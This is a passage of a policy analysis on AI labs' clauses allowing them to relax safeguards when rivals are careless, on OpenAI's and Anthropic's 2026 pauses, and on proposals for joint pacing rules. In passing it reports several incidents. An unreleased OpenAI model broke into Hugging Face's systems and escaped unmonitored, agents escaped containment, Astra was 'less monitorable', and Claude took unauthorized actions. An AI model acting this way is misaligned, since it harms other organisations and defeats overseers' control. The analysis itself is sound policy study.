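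The third draft already included something like a reference model, since developers were to take "safe originator models" into account when they analysed risks. That phrase does not concern a rival's bad conduct. It is unclear whether the detailed measures in any of the three drafts gave rivals a larger role, but developers can rely only on the final text, which does not permit them to relax safeguards when rivals do.

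Britain had no comparable regime. The Code's lead drafters said in July 2025 that the UK's AI Security Institute had no regulation to enforce.

### OpenAI's legal document without the clause

OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework of May 28, 2026 as both its framework under California's law and the public summary of a longer framework it maintains under the EU Code. The published document has no clause letting OpenAI relax safeguards when rivals do, but the longer EU framework might.

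In the new framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it enough. This promise has no exception for a rival's behaviour. OpenAI also agrees to record why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. The framework keeps the fixed 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons.

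Rivals' models could still affect OpenAI's judgement. The company lists market analyses and "insights from other deployed models" among the sources for its risk assessments, and does not limit those models to its own. Section 4.2 of the Preparedness Framework is similar, and neither requires an announcement.

OpenAI could not use the clause in its voluntary Preparedness Framework to excuse a breach of its new Californian framework. If it invoked the clause to drop its identity checks and the remaining risk exceeded acceptable levels, it would break the Californian framework, however careless the rival had been. But that framework does not specifically require identity checks or say how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI could therefore drop the checks, decide that the risk was still acceptable, and comply without mentioning the clause.

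The conditions attached to the clause may have lost any legal force for the same reason. California penalises a company that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". If that phrase covers only the document OpenAI chose as its framework, the Attorney General could not enforce the promises to announce any reduction in safeguards and to stay more protective than the rival.

Two arguments weigh against that conclusion. California defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition too. OpenAI also writes that the two documents together describe its practices. The Attorney General could therefore argue that both are binding. OpenAI could answer that the law requires one framework and that the company has identified which document that is. OpenAI's answer seems somewhat stronger,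 because the company explains that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law.

The ban on misleading statements is a better way to enforce the promises. It covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appears. If OpenAI quietly relaxed its safeguards while its website still promised to acknowledge such changes publicly, the Attorney General could argue that the promise had become misleading. OpenAI would have to show that it had acted reasonably and in good faith, which would be difficult if it had deliberately kept the change secret.

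Leaving the clause out of the new framework also makes the clause easier for OpenAI to change. The company must publish material updates to the new framework within 30 days, with reasons, and present them to its board's safety committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary. If the Preparedness Framework is purely voluntary, OpenAI could weaken or delete the clause's conditions without taking these steps.

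Regulation can also bring back something a company has dropped. Thirteen months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it included harmful manipulation in its new Frontier Governance Framework because the EU Code requires developers to assess that risk. The commitment is modest, since OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. But OpenAI left out the conditions of its competitor clause, because no rule required it to include them.

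## From company clauses to proposals for joint limits, August to December 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its competitor clause. During recent testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also found that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have Critical cyber capability, the highest level in the framework.

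By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for rules that would bind their competitors. In their own policies, both companies had dealt with careless competitors by allowing themselves to relax their safeguards.

### Whether OpenAI's clause survives

In its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes stricter monitoring, alignment work and security, and promises to "evolve" the framework to bring these together. The announcement sets no condition about rivals. OpenAI says it needs an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, which suggests it will add to the framework more than it deletes, but it does not say what will happen to section 4.3.

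OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival without monitoring could spend that power on research, so a company facing competition might well be tempted to drop this safeguard. The safety argument for dropping it would be weak, though, because the monitoring exists partly to catch OpenAI's own models attacking other systems, and a rival's carelessness does not make such an attack less likely. OpenAI had learned the need for monitoring from experience, since it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, as Constantin reported in August.

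On November 18 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards at three stages of a model's development. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests and closely monitors them when its staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment once the public has access. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that training takes place offline and that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

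The document's headings cover these stages and the handling of incidents, and none refers to competitors or marginal risk. This is weak evidence that OpenAI has dropped the clause, because Section 4.3 was only a short passage and the new document does not carry the Preparedness Framework's name. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version on September 1, when it rated Astra as Critical. It is uncertain whether the clause remained in force after the autumn, and OpenAI may have no legal duty to announce any removal, because it left the clause out of its Californian framework.

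It is also unclear whether any developer has ever invoked such a clause. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so its announcements should mention any use of section 4.3. Its August post describes only tighter safeguards. Anthropic would have to explain in a Risk Report any decision that relied on its rivals' conduct. Google DeepMind accepted no such duty, so it could have used its clause without saying so. Answering the question properly would require searching every system card, Risk Report and safety announcement published since the clauses appeared.

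### The pauses as evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 for safety reasons. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks.

| Company and time | What it stopped | What it was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
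| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence that the model would behave as intended |
| OpenAI, August | Many research tasks involving Astra | A stricter security standard |
| Anthropic, after incidents in July | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Manual review or better monitoring, for the parts still paused |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next models, until January | Better security for the weights, and better alignment |
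| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Better detection of misuse |

None of the conditions in the last column concerns a competitor. OpenAI had already said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It told Axios that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This was the ordinary rule for Critical models, and OpenAI did not mention the framework's exception for careless rivals.

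The restraint on Astra was brief. OpenAI launched the model on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning, as Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) noted in a letter to the company. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop, since it could hardly continue as before after one of its models had attacked another company. The August pause is therefore fairly weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if the only reason to stop were a higher risk to other people.

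Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents involving its own models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also stopped external cyber tests of unreleased models and again called for the whole industry to pace itself.

The delay that Anthropic announced on November 30 is a better test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral". In February, Anthropic's chief science officer had said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were blazing ahead, and competitors were still advancing in November. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap the day before Amodei's announcement.

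Anthropic's own policy probably did not require the delay. According to Constantin, the company had said a few weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. This appears to be the threshold in Appendix A, and if so, the appendix's two promises to delay had become relevant for the first time. But one holds only while Anthropic has a significant lead, and Amodei wrote that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". The other holds only if there is strong evidence that every comparable competitor can argue that its models are safe, and such evidence would be very hard to get.

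Anthropic did more in November than it had promised in February. It also said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, and it did not make this conditional on its lead over rivals. This counts against the claim that competition leaves a company no room for restraint. But it does not show that Anthropic would hold back for a year, the kind of delay that worried the people who rewrote its policy.

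The six-week delay may also have slowed Anthropic's progress by less than six weeks, because its other research continued. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, expects a larger effect from Anthropic's decision to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

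Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day. This slightly weakens the commercial case for competitor clauses, which depends on investors punishing caution. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, so the price may have risen for other reasons.

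### What officials asked for

The lawmakers who came closest to the subject of the clauses were Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who had each written a state law on frontier AI. On September 4 they called on the leading developers to immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the companies would negotiate together, with third parties verifying compliance. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, describes the aim as pacing the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up.

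The press release mentions companies that "continue racing while governments work to catch up", but not the passages in which those companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards. The requested pact would make those passages largely unnecessary. The lawmakers' own statutes in California and New York mostly hold a company to whatever it has written. The pact would go further by requiring companies to agree on something first.

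On September 9, Blumenthal sent OpenAI a letter demanding answers to seven questions by September 24. He asked for a list of incidents in which the company's agents had escaped containment. He also asked whether the company had restricted an independent audit, and why it had released Astra after disclosing that the model was "less monitorable" than its predecessors. He said OpenAI appeared to put performance and profit first, but he did not mention the clause or the Preparedness Framework.

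Blumenthal could easily have also asked whether rivals' models had influenced the decision to release Astra, which section 4.2 would not require OpenAI to disclose. His last question was whether the company had rejected any recommendation from its board's safety committee, and the answer might reveal something similar.

The White House took a broader approach in its Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29. According to Amodei, the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his own proposal to place outside evaluators inside each company. He does not mention competitor clauses when describing the accord.

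Such evaluators could still affect the clauses by finding out whether a company had accepted weaker safeguards because of a rival. To do so, they would need to see how the company reached its decisions, as well as its test results.

Some members of Congress were instead considering emergency powers, and by August 10 they had stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) from Rep. Lieu's office. Finding out whether anyone in Congress addressed the clauses themselves would also require checking the texts of the FRONTIER Act and the Banks-Schiff antitrust proposal.

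### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026) set out his first plan in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He thought that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

He proposed three steps:

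1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of everyone else. The second step needs the whole industry, and Amodei wrote that some forms of it would need government support for legal reasons. He argued that coordination would let developers spend time on safety work without losing commercial advantage. Companies write competitor clauses for much the same reason, to avoid losing that advantage by acting alone.

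In the November essay he turned to legislation. He wants companies to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and wants government agencies or licensed third parties to test the model. He would also make embedded evaluators compulsory. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The fifth principle is pacing, which the Associated Press report describes as blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

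A developer under such a law could not defend a dangerous release by arguing that another release was more dangerous. Amodei also wants existing liability law to stay in force, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company would remain responsible for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if it had complied with the new rules. If it had weakened a safeguard because a rival had done so, it would have to persuade a court that this was reasonable.

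Amodei's defence of his company's strategy also weakens the case for the clauses. He believes in a "Race to the Top", in which one developer's good practices spread to others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this is true, a safeguard reduces risk directly and also puts pressure on rivals to adopt it. A company that considers only marginal risk when deciding whether to drop a safeguard will miss the second benefit.

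Mowshowitz accepts that the recruiting effect is real but thinks it has a serious drawback, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that pushes its rivals to go faster. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A leader has an obvious interest in a rule that preserves the current order. Even so, Karpf reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the first essay, which would be odd if they saw it only as a way to hold them back.

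### OpenAI's call for shared thresholds

On the day of Blumenthal's letter, Chris Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the industry needed shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He supported mandatory national rules and offered to start on voluntary ones with other laboratories in the meantime, "with or without government support". He also wrote that developers who could not meet certain safety standards without slowing down should put the standards first.

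Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, also criticised what he called a "fragmented system of private governance", in which laboratories largely set their own rules. Competitor clauses are a product of that system. He did not mention OpenAI's own clause, and his promise to slow or stop when a system is too dangerous includes no exception for what rivals do.

A later post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI was more specific, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from December 1. They proposed limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, and the limits would move as confidence in safety grew.

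The summary also reports OpenAI's argument that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. No company had given that reason in the safety policies GovAI examined in 2025, but OpenAI was now using it openly to support a rule for everyone.

### How a joint rule would remove the reason for a clause

A joint rule would address both usual reasons for these clauses. If competitors had to keep the same safeguards, a company would not lose customers to a laxer rival, and an attacker would have no laxer model to switch to. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework applies only when a rival lacks comparable safeguards, so a rival that followed the rule would be unlikely to trigger it.

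In the earlier invented example, five developers kept their full safeguards, but one careless rival still accounted for 1.0 of the 1.25 percentage points of yearly risk. If a joint rule made that rival as careful as the others, the total would fall to 0.30 percentage points.

Some companies have said that they would accept such a bargain. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading developer as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". This reverses the usual competitor-conditional clause, because the company expects to show more restraint if its rivals do.

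Whether exchanging such promises would be enough depends on what a company gains by cheating. Suppose two developers each choose to slow down or race, and we use invented scores for how much each likes the result. Each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a developer that slows down alone gets 0.

If racing alone is worth 2, a developer that knows its rival will slow down does best to slow down too, so the two need only a reliable way to check on each other. If racing alone is worth 4, each would break the agreement even if it were certain the other would keep it, so they would also need a penalty greater than 1 for breaking it.

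The developer quoted in Lawfare in effect claims to be in the first situation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, which is the second situation. He is probably right about at least one of these companies, so a pact without penalties, such as the one the state lawmakers described in their press release, would be fragile.

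An agreement between competitors to slow down may also break American antitrust law, since the authorities normally object when companies agree to limit what they produce. Another Lawfare article describes laboratories' fear that cooperating on safety will bring an investigation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on what the law permits. A rule made by Congress would largely avoid this problem, unlike a pact that companies negotiate among themselves. The state lawmakers' press release does not mention the antitrust risk.

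#### A common measure

The parties would have to agree on which models the rule covers. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Developers could compare scores only if they all used the same text and method. Perplexity also does not measure safeguards, and two models with similar scores may differ a lot in how well they can attack a network.

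OpenAI wants the first check on safeguards to be how well people can monitor a model, but it did not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass. OpenAI had disclosed that Astra, its newest model, was harder to monitor, so a strict version of this check could have delayed Astra.

Amodei's waiting period is simpler because it is measured in days, but somebody would still have to decide which models are capable enough to trigger it. Lifland estimates that a period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He considers both estimates highly uncertain. He supports the idea but would prefer a longer period, together with limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He is sceptical of rules that depend on proof of safety, because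 researchers cannot yet assess these risks well enough to avoid disputes.

#### Verification

Amodei sees embedded evaluators as the key to verification and compares them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The terms of their access would matter a great deal, because an evaluator who sees one week of records cannot tell whether a company kept its promises for a year. Blumenthal complained, citing the New York Times, that OpenAI had given the organisations investigating its security incident data from only one week.

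Evaluators could also make the existing clauses easier to use, because both OpenAI's and Anthropic's depend on evidence about rivals that neither company can easily get today. If evaluators worked inside every laboratory and could share their conclusions, OpenAI would have better grounds for invoking its clause, and Anthropic would have fewer excuses for not delaying.

#### Developers who stay outside

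If a rule binds only some developers, the others can still trigger the clauses. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a long slowdown in the United States alone would use up that lead. He rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

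Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Altman has suggested putting pressure on outsiders through an American-led international forum, which would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. This might work on a company that wants American customers, but it would do little about a developer that gives its model away, because anyone can run a downloadable model without access to anyone's market.

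OpenAI has not proposed to close that gap. Lehane expects open models to approach today's frontier and become widely available, but he does not want safety rules to become a policy on open models "by another name". He would apply the rules only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems. That is reasonable for small companies, but a developer could still cite a downloadable model just below the frontier as a reason to relax its safeguards.

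Members of a pact would probably want a way out if an outsider with poor safeguards overtook them. Such an exit would amount to a competitor clause for the whole group. It could still be safer than separate clauses if evaluators, rather than the company that wanted to relax its safeguards, decided whether the outsider was as dangerous as claimed, and if members had to account for their combined effect on risk.

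### Whether reporters made the connection

Reporters covered the pauses and the proposals widely, but several prominent articles do not connect them with the clauses. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) does not mention that the document OpenAI was rewriting contained such a clause, even though it quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the need to prepare for similar developments "outside of OpenAI".

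Axios also wrote, as Constantin had in August, that most of the framework dated back to 2023. But OpenAI had replaced the 2023 version with a substantially different one in April 2025, and the clause was among the additions. Readers of either article would have had little reason to look for a new clause.

The reports on Anthropic's November delay show a similar gap. Avery Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and the Associated Press both repeated Amodei's remark about how close American companies are to one another. The Associated Press also included the comparison with Chinese models. Neither report mentioned that Anthropic's policy makes some of its promises to delay depend on how close its competitors are.

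Beatrice Nolan's Fortune article, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), gave more background, reporting that prominent safety researchers had broken with the company and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Fortune had quoted OpenAI's clause in 2025, but Nolan's article mentions neither that clause nor Anthropic's appendix. Four articles are a small sample, and a proper archive search might well find a reporter who made the link. Mentioning the appendix would have helped Anthropic, because readers would have learned that its written policy probably allowed it to carry on.
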